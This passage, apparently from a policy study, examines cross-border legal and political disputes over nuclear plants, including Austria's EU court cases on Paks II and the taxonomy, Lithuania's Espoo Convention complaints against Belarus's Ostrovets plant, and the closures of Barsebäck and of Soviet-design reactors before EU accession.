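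Energiaklub, a Hungarian policy institute critical of the project, wrote in *The EU Court of Justice Overturns State Aid for Paks II* that the plant's future was in serious doubt, but Viktor Orbán's government continued with the project. In November 2025, two months after the judgment, the Hungarian nuclear regulator permitted the first concrete for the new reactors' foundations, and workers poured it in February 2026. The annulment did not affect the regulator's powers, because the construction licence of August 2022 did not depend on the aid decision.

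In a 2008 judgment about CELF, a French book exporter, the Court of Justice held that state aid becomes unlawful when a court annuls the Commission's approval of it. Even if the Commission later approves the aid again, the recipient may have to pay interest for the time it held the money unlawfully. That could be a serious expense for a private company, but the Hungarian state owns the recipient at Paks II, so it would be paying any interest to its own owner.

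In April 2026 Lorenz said that Paks II had no valid approval and that the Commission was preparing a new decision. The same month, Hungarian voters voted out Orbán's government. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, had suggested during the campaign that Paks II's price was too high, and in May he announced a review of the project and its contracts. World Nuclear News' *Work programme being planned for next year, as Paks II audit continues* (2026) reports that construction was continuing in November while Paks II's own management carried out an audit.

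The government was also exploring replacements for Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation in charge of the project, according to a Reuters investigation. Digges (2026) discusses the investigation for the environmental group Bellona in *Hungary weighs breaking with Rosatom as nuclear plant build tests Russian influence*. By February, Hungary had spent more than €2 billion, including about €1.1 billion paid to Rosatom. Bellona expert Dmitry Gorchakov estimated that a new contractor could delay the plant by another five to ten years. He suspected that the talk of replacing Rosatom was a bargaining tactic, since Hungary's existing reactors run on Russian fuel.

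*A Roszatom elkötelezett Paks II. folytatása mellett* (Diószegi-Horváth, 2026) reports that Rosatom maintains there are no legal or economic grounds for stopping Paks II, and that Hungary would owe substantial compensation if it did. The annulment makes the legal part of this claim harder to accept, because a Commission finding against the direct award would leave Hungary unable to finance the plant as planned. Whether Hungary would still owe compensation depends on the contract. On 7 December 2026, Teraz.sk's *Rozhodnutie o dostavbe Paks II sa odkladá najmenej do marca* (2026) reported that the decision on the project would not come before March, because the review needed more time than expected.

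Austria's victory is one of several reasons for this uncertainty, and probably not the main one. The new government's stated concern was the price, which the speaker in the Nationalrat said had risen from €12 billion to about €20 billion. Russia's war against Ukraine and exceptionally low water in the Danube, which the reactors need for cooling, have also counted against the project.

### The sustainable investment label

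Austria's third case, T-625/22, concerned private investment. The EU taxonomy determines which economic activities count as environmentally sustainable, and in 2022 the Commission added certain nuclear and fossil gas activities to it. This label doesn't provide public money, but it helps companies raise funds from investors who want sustainable projects. *40 Jahre nach Tschernobyl* (2026), a dossier by the Austrian parliament's administration (Parlamentsdirektion), says the label steered more investment towards nuclear power.

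Austria sued on 7 October 2022, and the General Court dismissed the case on 10 September 2025, the day before the Paks II judgment. According to *Urteil des Gerichts der EU vom 10. September 2025 zur Aufnahme* (Rathke, Lackmann and von den Hoff), a research note for the German parliament, the judges rejected Austria's procedural complaints because the Commission had met its duties on consultation and transparency. They also accepted that nuclear generation emits almost no greenhouse gases and that low-carbon alternatives could not yet meet demand continuously and reliably.

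In this case, unlike the two on state aid, the judges addressed accidents. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), they found that the Commission had taken "sufficient account" of serious reactor accidents and radioactive waste. They also found that the Commission did not have to demand more protection than existing rules provided, or to consider armed conflict and sabotage, and that Austria's arguments about drought and other climate hazards were too speculative.

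That finding covers a category of investment across the EU. The judges did not examine a particular reactor or estimate how an accident would affect people in Austria. They accepted the existing rules as the benchmark, which left national regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Austria announced an appeal on 20 November 2025, according to Vindobona's *Austria Appeals Against Taxonomy Ruling in Dispute over “Green” Nuclear Power* (2025). VIENNA.AT's *Gas and Nuclear Power Classified as Sustainable* reports that Austria accuses the General Court of applying the wrong standard of review, which determines how closely judges examine the Commission's assessment. Austria also argues that the Commission used a delegated regulation, a technical measure made under powers granted by the EU's legislature, to decide fundamental policy questions that such a regulation may not settle.

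### Which states took sides

Other member states may intervene in such cases to support either party. Luxembourg, which has no reactors but lies close to the French plant at Cattenom, was Austria's only supporter in all three.

| Case and court | For Austria | For the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Hinkley Point C, General Court, 2018 | Luxembourg | Czech Republic, France, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, United Kingdom |
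| Hinkley Point C, Court of Justice, 2020 | Luxembourg | Czech Republic, France, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia, United Kingdom |
| Paks II, General Court, 2022 | Luxembourg | Czech Republic, France, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia, United Kingdom |
| Paks II, Court of Justice, 2025 | Luxembourg | Czech Republic, France, Hungary, Poland |
| Sustainable investment, General Court, 2025 | Luxembourg | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Finland, France, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia |

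Every state on the Commission's side either had nuclear plants or, like Poland, planned to build them. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 but did not support Austria in any of these cases, and neither did Ireland, although Hinkley Point C is much closer to Ireland than to Austria. The number of supporters does not decide a case, as the Paks II result shows. The governments' positions matter more for Austria's chances of changing the law, since all of them would have to agree to amend the treaties.

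### Delay, cost and the limits of an annulment

A lawsuit over aid does not by itself stop construction, because the Commission's approval normally stays in force unless judges annul it. EDF committed itself to Hinkley Point C in September 2016, while Austria's case was before the General Court. In 2019 EDF announced that the project would cost £1.9 billion to £2.9 billion more, but Enerdata, an energy research company, attributes the increase to difficult ground conditions. Lenders may charge more for a project whose subsidy is in dispute, though this effect would be hard to separate from those of the many other risks of building a reactor.

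The Commission approved the subsidy for Paks II in 2017, and the court annulled that approval in 2025. Construction had still not begun, but the lawsuit did not cause the early delay, because Hungary had no construction licence until 2022. The annulment means the Commission must examine the subsidy again, and more litigation may follow. This is a bigger setback for Hungary while its government is undecided than it would be if the government were determined to build.

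The ruling has consequences for other projects. Lorenz mentions a legal opinion, published by GLOBAL 2000, that Austria could challenge the Commission's approval of aid for Poland's first nuclear plant because there was no tender. Governments that want to avoid such a challenge can invite bids. That might delay a plant by a year or two, but it might also make it cheaper and more likely to go ahead, which is the opposite of what Austria wants.

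A tender would not make the plant safer for Austrians either, unless the winning bid offered a safer design. If Hungary awarded the same contract to the same Russian company after a proper competition, it would correct the defect the judges found without changing the accident risk. Austria did not obtain a ruling on that risk, an additional safety measure or a place in the licensing procedure in either subsidy case.

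Such suits are also possible only when an EU member grants the subsidy. Britain left the EU's state aid system at the end of 2020, so Austria had no Commission approval to challenge when the British government later financed Sizewell C. Lithuania likewise had no approval to challenge when Belarus, which has never belonged to the EU, built a plant at Ostrovets with a Russian loan.

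## Lithuania and the Belarusian plant at Ostrovets

Lithuania could not use EU law against Belarus, so it relied mainly on the Espoo Convention, which both states had joined. In 2011 it complained about Belarus's planned nuclear plant at Ostrovets, near their border. The convention's parties found Belarus in breach in 2014 and again in 2019. The first reactor nevertheless began supplying electricity in November 2020 and the second in May 2023. Lithuania refused to buy the plant's electricity, stocked iodine tablets and, with Latvia and Estonia, left the power grid it had shared with Belarus and Russia.

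### Distance from Vilnius and the people at risk

The plant has two Russian VVER-1200 reactors, a larger and newer type than the VVER-1000s at Temelín, with a total output of about 2,400 megawatts. The Council of the European Union's *Intermediary Sessions of the Meetings of the Parties to the Convention* (2018), a note that Lithuania wrote for other EU governments, puts Vilnius 40 kilometres away. *The EIA Process of the Belarus Nuclear Power Plant* (2014), a fact sheet presenting Lithuania's case, puts it about 50 kilometres away. Both figures are defensible, because the city's eastern edge is about 40 kilometres from the reactors and its centre is slightly more than 50.

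More than half a million people live in Vilnius. In a 2018 note, Lithuania warned that a severe accident would unavoidably affect the capital and up to a third of the country's population, which would be more than 900,000 people. Roughly the same number live within 100 kilometres of the plant, the distance within which IAEA guidance advises governments to prepare to relocate people from contaminated places. This is the number of people who might need protection and should not be read as an estimate of how many an accident would harm.

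The location is unusual but not unique, since the French plant at Cattenom is even closer to Luxembourg City.

### How Belarus chose the site

Belarusian planners narrowed 74 possible sites down to three. Two of these, Krasnaya Polyana and Kukshinovo, were in the east of the country, far from Lithuania. Nuclear Engineering International's *Belarus chooses site for 2016 plant* reports that the Belarusian environmental assessment preferred Ostrovets, 23 kilometres from the Lithuanian border, for geological reasons. The eastern sites lay on chalk that groundwater could dissolve, so the ground might sink.

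Avoiding unstable ground is a good reason for choosing a site. A neighbour would still want to know how serious the problem was, whether engineers could have solved it, and how much weight the planners gave to the chosen site being 50 kilometres from Vilnius.

Belarus began work on the plant before it sent its Espoo notification on 24 August 2009. Lithuania's fact sheet dates the choice of site and the first preparatory work to 2008, while 15min's *Lithuania waits for UN committee's ruling on Belarus nuclear plant project* dates the start of work to January 2009. Lithuania already knew about the project, because the two governments had been in contact about it since 2008, but the formal procedure started too late to influence the choice between the three sites.

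### The complaint of 2011 and the first findings

Lithuania complained to the Implementation Committee in June 2011 that Belarus was pressing ahead with the project without having answered Lithuania's questions or organised public hearings and consultations between the governments.

The committee published its findings in April 2013. According to a summary by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee finds that Belarus breached the international convention*, the committee found that Belarus had failed to inform the Lithuanian public and experts in time and had told Lithuania about the site only after choosing it. The committee did not accept every accusation, finding that Belarus had established an assessment procedure in law and that its notice had the required contents.

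The parties endorsed these findings in June 2014. In 2019 they added findings about the reasons for choosing Ostrovets.

| Article | What the host state must do | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(6) | Let the neighbour's public take part on equal terms with its own | Breach | No new finding |
| 4(1) | Include the required information in the assessment documents | No finding | Breach |
| 4(2) | Get the documents to the neighbour and its public in time for comments | Breach | No new finding |
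| 5(a) | Consult the neighbour on alternatives and ways to reduce the harm | Breach | Breach |
| 6(1) | Take due account of the assessment, comments and consultations in its decision | Breach | Breach |
| 6(2) | Send the neighbour the decision with its reasons | Breach | No new finding |

Belarus tried to correct the procedure in June 2013 by sending Lithuania an assessment report of about 1,000 pages. According to Lithuania's fact sheet, the Lithuanian version was evidently a machine translation. It translated the nuclear "plant" as vegetation and named Uzbekistan instead of Lithuania, and most of its sentences made no sense. Lithuanian experts read the English version and concluded that it was the 2010 report without updates.

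Belarus wanted to discuss the report with the Lithuanian public within two weeks. Lithuania asked for more time and a hearing in Vilnius, but Belarus held the event in Ostrovets on 17 August 2013. Lithuanians needed a passport, a Belarusian visa and their own transport to attend. Almost 200 people came. Most were from Visaginas, the town built for workers at Lithuania's closed Ignalina nuclear plant, and few were from Vilnius. The fact sheet is partisan, and its claim that organisers selected the participants is based on press reports. Even without such selection, the visa requirement made it much harder for people in Vilnius to take part than for people in Ostrovets.

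Belarus issued the licences and decrees for building both reactors between October 2013 and February 2014. By the time the parties to the Espoo Convention made their decision in June 2014, Belarus had already taken the decision that Lithuania had hoped to influence. The parties asked Belarus to continue the assessment, answer Lithuania's questions and send Lithuania a final decision that complied with the convention, but they did not ask it to stop building. *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention* (Mitev, 2014) reports that they also asked Belarus to approach the IAEA for an independent assessment.

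A few days later, Iya Malkina, Belarus's first deputy environment minister, said there were no discrepancies between the plant's assessment and the convention, according to *BelNPP EIA procedures in compliance with Espoo Convention* (2014) by the state news agency BelTA. She based this on the committee's analysis of Belarusian legislation. The committee had accepted that Belarus had a legal procedure, but it had also found that Belarus broke the convention when it assessed this plant.

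### The decision on the site in 2019

The Implementation Committee then examined the substance of the assessment. After the postponement in Minsk in 2017, the parties voted in Geneva on 7 February 2019 to endorse the Committee's conclusions. According to the wording quoted in Charter97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*, the documents referred to alternative sites and selection criteria but did not "provide sufficient information to support and justify" the choice of Ostrovets.

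This was a stronger result for Lithuania than a finding about late letters, because it concerned the reasons for choosing the site. The parties did not decide that Ostrovets was unsafe or that another site would have been better, so the Belarusian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) was right that the decision was not a verdict on the plant's safety. But Lithuania needed the missing information to judge whether Belarus had exposed Vilnius to an avoidable risk.

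The foreign ministry also objected that neither the convention nor the committee's rules define "sufficient", and that the committee had not explained which gaps Belarus should have filled or given it a chance to comment officially on the claims. The convention indeed does not say how detailed the description of alternative sites must be, and a host state that wants to comply would benefit from such a standard. Even without one, a host can be expected to explain why it rejected the other two sites on its shortlist.

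Belarus also complained about the vote. In BelTA's *The decision of Geneva Meeting undermined the credibility of the Espoo Convention* (2019), its environment ministry said that the EU had voted as a bloc of 28 and made the outcome obvious in advance. The ministry refused to attach importance to decisions adopted without consensus.

The EU had great influence, but its 28 votes alone would have met the three-quarters requirement only if nine or fewer other states had voted against. Lithuania had openly asked its EU partners for solidarity before the meeting, so Belarus had some reason to suspect that loyalty as well as evidence would influence the vote.

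Later decisions weaken the Belarusian complaint. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Parties to the Espoo Convention reaffirmed that Belarus had failed to comply* that on 11 December 2020, five weeks after the first reactor joined the grid, the parties reaffirmed the breach and told Belarus to apply the convention properly in future. They reaffirmed it again in December 2023, this time unanimously, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of the Environment's *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023). At the same meeting they found that Belarus's national law also breached the convention, which undermined the defence Malkina had offered in 2014.

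### Belarus's claim that Lithuania refused to talk

Belarus said that it had acted in good faith and that Lithuania wanted to block the plant for political and economic reasons. Malkina (2016), in *Speech of the head of Belarusian delegation*, told the committee that Belarus had officially invited Lithuania to consultations more than ten times since 2011. She listed ten dates between February 2012 and December 2015 and said Lithuania had accepted none of the invitations. Belarus had also offered a joint body for post-project analysis and a shared radiation monitoring system covering nuclear sites in both countries.

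Lithuania has a similar list. According to its fact sheet, its environment ministry proposed a public hearing in Lithuania seven times from 2013 onwards, and Belarus ignored every proposal. Both lists can be true, because the two governments wanted to discuss different things. Lithuania wanted to complete the assessment, including the comparison of sites, before Belarus treated its decision as final. Belarus already regarded the decision as final and offered to discuss how to monitor the plant. If Lithuania had accepted the monitoring talks, Belarus could have cited them as proof that the assessment was over. But by refusing, Lithuania lost opportunities to obtain data.

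Belarus also refused the committee's proposal for a three-party commission to examine the disputed technical questions. Malkina objected that the convention had no precedent for such a body, that its financing was unclear and that Lithuania would use it to cause delay. She also thought it could achieve little because the two governments did not trust each other, though an outside chair might have helped them.

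Her evidence of Lithuania's political motives included remarks by the Lithuanian politician Gabrielius Landsbergis, who wanted to stop the project's financing. Lithuania did oppose the plant as a whole, but unlike Austria, it did not oppose nuclear power itself. It had planned its own new plant at Visaginas, beside the Ignalina reactors and very close to Belarus, until voters rejected the idea in an advisory referendum in 2012. The Belarusian foreign ministry said that Lithuania had turned down Belarusian proposals to build a plant jointly.

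Given this history, Lithuania cannot consistently object to all reactors near borders. The history does not undermine its objection to a site near Vilnius, however, because a plant at Visaginas would not have been nearly as close to Minsk.

### What the international reviews covered

Belarus could cite several international missions as evidence of the plant's quality. The missions examined different things, and most did not assess the choice of site.

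An IAEA team visited Ostrovets in 2017 to review the site and its protection against external events. Lithuania had been asking for such a mission since 2013, but complained in a 2018 note that Belarus had deliberately limited its scope. According to the note, the team did not assess population density, seismic activity, the site's geological suitability or the environmental assessment. If that is accurate, the team could not confirm the geological argument for preferring Ostrovets or test Lithuania's main objection, the number of people nearby.

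In 2011 Belarus also volunteered for the EU's stress tests, which examine how a plant would cope with extreme events such as earthquakes and the loss of all power. It presented its report in October 2017. In July 2018 the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) endorsed a review that, according to Lithuania, identified serious deficiencies. World Nuclear News' *Ensreg returns to Ostrovets* reports that Belarus then drew up an action plan with 23 areas for improvement.

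Lithuania wanted Belarus to carry out every recommendation before start-up. ENSREG instead followed up in two phases after the first reactor had started, partly because of the Covid pandemic. The first phase covered only seven priority issues, according to World Nuclear News' *Ensreg approves Ostrovets peer review report*. A European Parliament committee regretted the plant's "hasty launch", as reported in NucNet's *Government approves implementation of IAEA review recommendations* (2021).

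The IAEA's operational reviews were more favourable. World Nuclear News' *International team notes improvements at Ostrovets* reports that in October 2021 a six-member team checked the response to recommendations from 2019 and observed "significant improvements", though some areas still needed work. A separate IAEA mission found that the Belarusian regulator still had to adapt its inspections and inspector training to an operating plant. These reviews are reasonable evidence that Belarus was improving how it ran and supervised the reactors, but they cannot replace the missing comparison of sites.

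### The electricity ban and the protective measures

Lithuania began to act on its own before the parties to the Espoo Convention ruled on the site in 2019. In April 2017 its parliament, the Seimas, passed a law that keeps electricity from unsafe nuclear plants in non-EU countries out of the Lithuanian market. A second law, in June, declared Ostrovets such a plant and a threat to national security, the environment and public health. Lithuania later cited the 2019 decision as "hard proof" that its refusal to accept the electricity was justified, according to the Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity*. The decision thus gave a national trade measure some international support, although the convention provides for no such sanction.

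Lithuania's grid operator stopped commercial electricity trade with Belarus on 3 November 2020, the day the plant's first reactor joined the grid. Belarusian electricity could still reach Lithuania because the Baltic states operated in one synchronised system with Russia and Belarus, in which power flows along every available line regardless of who has bought it. Traders could also import Russian electricity through Latvia, and the Baltic governments disagreed about how to keep Belarusian power out of those imports. That trade ended in May 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

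On 8 February 2025 the three Baltic states disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian power system, and the next day they joined the continental European grid. This also closed the physical route for electricity from Ostrovets. The project cost about €1.6 billion, of which the EU paid roughly three-quarters. Only a small part of that cost is due to the Ostrovets dispute, because the Baltic governments mainly wanted to end Moscow's control over their grid's frequency, and would have wanted this even without the plant.

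The emergency preparations were much cheaper. Lithuania bought about four million iodine tablets for roughly €900,000 and offered them free to people living within about 100 kilometres of the plant. Taken at the right time, the tablets keep radioactive iodine out of the thyroid, but they don't protect against caesium. In October 2019 Lithuania held a large accident exercise that included evacuating residents near the border. Pozirk's *Lithuania holding nuclear safety drill near Belarusian border* (2026) describes a later October exercise 30 kilometres from the plant, where personnel practised detecting smuggled radioactive material and responding to contamination.

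The tablets and drills could reduce the harm from an accident, and Lithuania did not need permission for them. They also left Lithuanian taxpayers paying part of the cost of Belarus's decision.

The ban closed a nearby export market to Belarus, but the plant remained usable because Belarus consumes the electricity itself. Natural gas fell from 95% to 65% of the country's energy balance after the reactors started. The cost to Lithuanian consumers is hard to estimate. Lithuania imported much of its electricity, so excluding a supplier may have raised prices, but the European gas crisis of 2021 and 2022 had a far larger effect. Now that the grids are separate, Lithuania cannot offer to buy electricity from Belarus in exchange for safety measures.

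### Faults, expansion plans and a new consultation

Belarus's handling of faults at the plant did little to reassure Lithuania. In July 2016 the first reactor's pressure vessel slipped during a lifting exercise, and the authorities confirmed this only after the press had reported it. Rosatom replaced the vessel. In November 2020, days after the first reactor joined the grid, voltage transformers failed and the reactor stopped generating electricity. Neither event released radiation, and early faults in electrical equipment are not unusual at a new plant.

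Belarusian officials talked in 2025 about adding a third reactor. In the Council of the European Union's March 2026 note *Environmental and safety implications of the Belarusian Nuclear Power Plant in Ostrovets*, Lithuania demanded that the plant's operation and expansion stop until independent experts had verified that the outstanding safety issues were resolved. It also said Belarus had not answered questions that Lithuania's nuclear regulator sent in May 2025. Poland, Estonia and Latvia supported Lithuania at the Council meeting, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission closely monitoring implementation of nuclear safety recommendations at Ostrovets*. In October, Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, raised the planned expansion with the head of the IAEA, according to Kauno diena's *Su TATENA vadovu susitikęs Kęstutis Budrys*.

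Belarus is consulting Lithuania on a related project, a planned radioactive waste facility with three possible locations. It notified Lithuania at the end of 2025, and Lithuania sent 27 comments on the scoping document. People in Lithuania worry about groundwater and the river Neris, which flows from Belarus through Vilnius. By July 2026 Belarus had delivered its assessment report, and the Lithuanian environment ministry invited the public to comment, according to ELTA's *Visuomenė kviečiama teikti pastabas dėl Baltarusijoje planuojamos radioaktyviųjų atliekų aikštelės*.

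Belarus has followed the order of the Espoo procedure more closely than it did in 2009, but Lithuania suspects the same fault as before. In its March note, Lithuania cites media reports from August 2025 that Belarus may already have preferred the location closest to Vilnius and begun related work at Ostrovets. Those reports are weaker evidence than the committee's findings on the plant, but if they are true, the three locations in the notice were not a real choice.

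The roles were reversed on 17 November 2026, when a fire broke out in a store at the first unit of Lithuania's Ignalina plant, four kilometres from Belarus. Firefighters put it out in a little over two hours, and Lithuania's regulator reported no injuries and no radiation danger. According to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Белоруссия направила спасателей к границе после пожара на Игналинской АЭС* (2026), the Belarusian emergencies ministry said that Lithuania had at first sent it no official information. The ministry sent specialists to check radiation near the border, and the Lithuanian regulator answered its request for details.

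### Belarus's treaty obligations in 2026

Belarus has left the Aarhus Convention but not the Espoo Convention. The Aarhus parties had found it in breach over Ostrovets in 2011, 2014 and 2017 because it had not effectively informed or involved the public. In October 2021 they also condemned as persecution the forced closure of Ecohome, a Belarusian environmental group that had campaigned against the plant. Arnika (2025), a Czech environmental group, recounts that Belarus lost its rights and privileges under the convention from 1 February 2022 because it did not reverse the closure. Belarus withdrew in protest, effective 24 October 2022.

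Belarus left the Aarhus Convention after being suspended, which is the convention's most severe sanction. A resident of Vilnius therefore no longer has a treaty right to request environmental information from the Belarusian authorities, or to complain to the Aarhus committee about what they have done since the withdrawal. The suspension was meant to protect such people, who now have fewer rights than they had before it.

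Under the Espoo Convention, Belarus must still notify and consult Lithuania about a third reactor, and Belarus continues to take part in the Convention's procedure. Both states sent the Convention's Implementation Committee annual reports on the Ostrovets decision for 2022 and 2023. The Belarusian NPP's *2024 Report on Results of Radiation and Environmental Monitoring* presents the plant's measurements as post-project analysis under Article 7. These measurements can show what the plant discharges in normal operation, but not whether Belarus had good reasons for building it at Ostrovets.

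The parties scheduled their next meeting for 1 to 4 December 2026 in Geneva. On 7 December, the Belarusian environment ministry maintained that the plant and the country's environmental law fully met international standards, according to *Минприроды* (Нестеров, 2026), an article in a Belarusian state newspaper.

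## Reactors that closed under pressure from abroad

Lithuania could not get the Ostrovets plant closed, but some foreign objectors have succeeded. Sweden closed the two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, in 1999 and 2005. Between 2002 and 2009 Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria shut eight Soviet-built reactors because the EU made this a condition of membership. No court or treaty body ordered any of these closures. Sweden had already decided to phase out nuclear power and picked the plant that most troubled its neighbour, while the three candidate states wanted EU membership, which the objectors could withhold.

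### The Danish campaign against Barsebäck

Barsebäck had two 600-megawatt reactors, which started up in 1975 and 1977. Copenhagen is 20 kilometres away, and the Swedish cities of Malmö, Lund and Landskrona lie within 30. *"The World's Worst Located Nuclear Power Plant"* (Kaijser and Meyer, 2018) reports that when the utility Sydkraft planned the plant in the mid-1960s, the site seemed ideal because it was close to customers in both Sweden and Denmark. A cable under the strait carried some of the electricity to Denmark.

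The Danish group OOA, the Organisation for Nuclear Information, formed in 1974 to oppose plans for reactors in Denmark. *Denmark* (Meyer 2019), a history of the country's nuclear debate, describes how OOA turned to Sweden's Barsebäck plant after the Danish government put those plans on hold in 1976. Danes and Swedes marched to the plant together every year. After the Three Mile Island accident in the United States in 1979, OOA collected about 320,000 signatures, or about one for every sixteen Danes, asking the Danish prime minister to demand the plant's closure. A joint Danish-Swedish committee examined Barsebäck in 1983 and 1984.

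In March 1985 the Danish parliament ruled out nuclear power in Denmark. This made it easier to object to the Barsebäck plant in neighbouring Sweden, although Denmark continued to import Swedish nuclear electricity. Danish Social Democrats introduced a motion for Barsebäck's closure on 22 April 1986, four days before the explosion at Chernobyl, and parliament took up the demand.

### The Swedish phase-out and its price

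Swedes voted on nuclear power in an advisory referendum in March 1980. All three options on the ballot involved phasing it out eventually, and parliament then set 2010 as the end date. In 1988 it added a timetable under which one Barsebäck reactor would close in 1995 and one at Ringhals, on the west coast, in 1996. According to the company history of Vattenfall, the state-owned utility, the energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, called this decision "irrevocable". Parliament dropped the timetable in 1991, after strong opposition from supporters of nuclear power.

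In 1997 the Social Democratic government agreed with two smaller parties to begin the phase-out after all. The Swedish Government's phase-out bill, *Lag om kärnkraftens avveckling*, let ministers end a company's right to run a reactor. They had to consider the reactor's location, and then other circumstances such as its age, design and importance to the energy system. The law was not a safety measure. A committee of the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, pointed out that a different law covered withdrawing a licence for new safety reasons.

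In February 1998 the Swedish government ordered Barsebäck 1 to shut down by the end of June. Sydkraft asked the Supreme Administrative Court to annul the order. It also complained to the European Commission of unreasonable discrimination, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden Appendix 1*. The court suspended the order in May 1998 but upheld it on 16 June 1999. In October 1999 Sydkraft applied for a further review, arguing that the closure broke the Swedish constitution and EU law and that the judges should have consulted the European Court of Justice (Sydkraft 1999).

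The reactor closed on 30 November 1999, 17 months late, under an agreement between Sydkraft, Vattenfall and the state. Sydkraft had demanded replacement generating capacity, not just money. NEI Magazine reports that Sydkraft received 25.8% of a new group combining Ringhals with Barsebäck 2, and that the government paid Vattenfall 2.65 billion kronor (roughly €300 million) for giving up that share of Ringhals. The operator's lawsuit delayed the closure, whereas Ireland had failed to obtain even a temporary halt at Sellafield. Swedish law protected Sydkraft's property right, and the phase-out law entitled the company to compensation as if the state had expropriated its property.

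Barsebäck 2 was to follow in 2001, but parliament had made its closure conditional on replacing the lost electricity. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the government spent two years negotiating a closure timetable for all the remaining reactors with their owners, then abandoned the talks. The reactor shut at midnight on 31 May 2005, while the two sides were still negotiating compensation. Modern Power Systems' *Barsebäck 2 closed* reports that people in Copenhagen celebrated.

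### How much Denmark contributed

Danish pressure better explains why Sweden chose Barsebäck than why it closed a plant. The phase-out came from the Swedish referendum and bargaining between Swedish political parties. Denmark wanted Barsebäck closed just as much in 1991 as in 1988, yet it could not stop Sweden from dropping the first timetable.

There is good evidence that Danish influence affected the choice of plant. Kaijser, in *The Referendum that Preserved Nuclear Power*, attributes the choice to Barsebäck's closeness to Copenhagen and says the plant was a nuisance in relations between the two governments for decades. If Sweden had chosen by age, it would have picked Oskarshamn 1, which started up in 1972. Design does not explain the choice either, because Oskarshamn 2, on the Baltic coast, was nearly identical to the Barsebäck reactors and generated electricity until 2013. In 1992 insulation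 clogged the emergency cooling strainers at Barsebäck 2, but the regulator found the same weakness in four other Swedish reactors, which went back into service after modifications.

However, Malmö and Lund are almost as close to Barsebäck as Copenhagen is, so the Swedish government had its own reasons to start the phase-out there. Closing the plant also let it show progress while keeping most of the country's nuclear power. By 2010, the ten remaining reactors had gained so much capacity that they could generate more electricity than all twelve had in 1985. Baltic Worlds (2011) notes that Sweden had closed no other plant because of the referendum.

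Sweden paid to close the Barsebäck reactors, although Danes shared the benefit. If the reactors had run until 2013, as their near twin at Oskarshamn did, they would have added about 22 reactor-years. At an assumed frequency of one core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years, the closure spared Denmark about a 1 in 4,500 chance of such an accident at Barsebäck.

Denmark did not obtain a lasting guarantee. Sweden repealed its phase-out policy in 2010 and now plans new reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden*. DK Havenergi's *Swedish politicians consider possible new nuclear power plant in Barsebäck* (2025) reports that local politicians were looking into building one on the old site. If the project goes ahead, Denmark would have the right to be consulted under the Espoo Convention but could not veto it.

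### The Nordic convention of 1974

Danes also had a legal route, at least in principle. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden signed *The Nordic Environmental Protection Convention (and Protocol)* (1974) on 19 February. Under Article 2, an authority deciding whether to permit a harmful activity must treat nuisance in another member country like nuisance at home. Article 3 lets anyone who is or may be affected challenge the permit before the host country's courts or authorities, and claim compensation, on the same terms as a local resident. Each state also appoints an authority to defend its environmental interests in the other states' proceedings.

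This arrangement avoids the problem Upper Austria faced when it sued ČEZ in Linz. A Dane would sue in Sweden under Swedish law, so no foreign court would have to judge a Swedish licence. If the host's government itself decides whether to permit an activity that would cause considerable nuisance abroad, either government may also demand an opinion from a joint commission, and the host must wait for it before deciding.

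The convention expressly covers ionising radiation, so Barsebäck's discharges fell within its scope. Accident risk arguably did too, because the definition includes nuisance that an activity "may entail". But the convention took effect only on 5 October 1976, when the first reactor was already running and the second was nearing completion. Under Article 15, the old rules still governed pending cases. The convention therefore came too late for the original permits, though it could have applied to later ones. Special agreements between its members, such as the Paris Convention on compensation for nuclear accidents, take precedence over it.

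There is no sign that Danes used the convention against Barsebäck. Meyer describes marches, petitions, diplomacy and lobbying, but no lawsuit under it. This fits Buns's (2022) finding in *Making a model* that the convention had hardly any practical consequences within the region. Six years after it took effect, Nordic environmental officials did not follow its principles and generally did not know of them. Buns argues that the four governments had mainly wanted a model for other countries to adopt, so that Norwegians and Swedes could one day sue British and German polluters over acid rain.

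A lawsuit would probably not have closed the plant. Equal access gives foreigners the same rights as locals, and Swedish residents had no general right to shut down a reactor that met its licence conditions.

### The price of EU membership

The eight reactors that closed for EU accession were of two early Soviet designs. Ignalina had two RBMKs, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, though these had later safety modifications. The other six were VVER-440/230s, the oldest pressurised water reactors that the Soviet Union exported.

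| Plant | Shut down | EU aid committed for 1999 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignalina 1 and 2, Lithuania | 31 December 2004 and 31 December 2009 | About €1.37 billion |
| Bohunice V1, units 1 and 2, Slovakia | 31 December 2006 and 31 December 2008 | About €0.61 billion |
| Kozloduy 1 and 2, Bulgaria | 31 December 2002 | About €0.87 billion for all four Kozloduy units |
| Kozloduy 3 and 4, Bulgaria | 31 December 2006 | Included above |

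In *Agenda 2000*, its 1997 enlargement plan, the European Commission said that RBMK and VVER-440/230 reactors could not be upgraded to internationally acceptable safety standards at reasonable cost. The World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession* notes that the Commission insisted on closure even though the operators had modified the reactors extensively. Neither design has full Western-style containment, and the VVER-440/230's original emergency cooling could cope only with small pipe breaks.

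The anti-nuclear group WISE pointed out in 1997 that a single EU member worried about reactors near its borders could in theory use its veto over enlargement to make their closure a condition of accession. Austria, which had long opposed Bohunice, was in that position. The countries closest to the other two plants had no veto, because Romania, across the Danube from Kozloduy, and Latvia and Belarus, near Ignalina, were not then EU members. Most of the pressure to close those two plants came from states farther away, acting together through the Commission.

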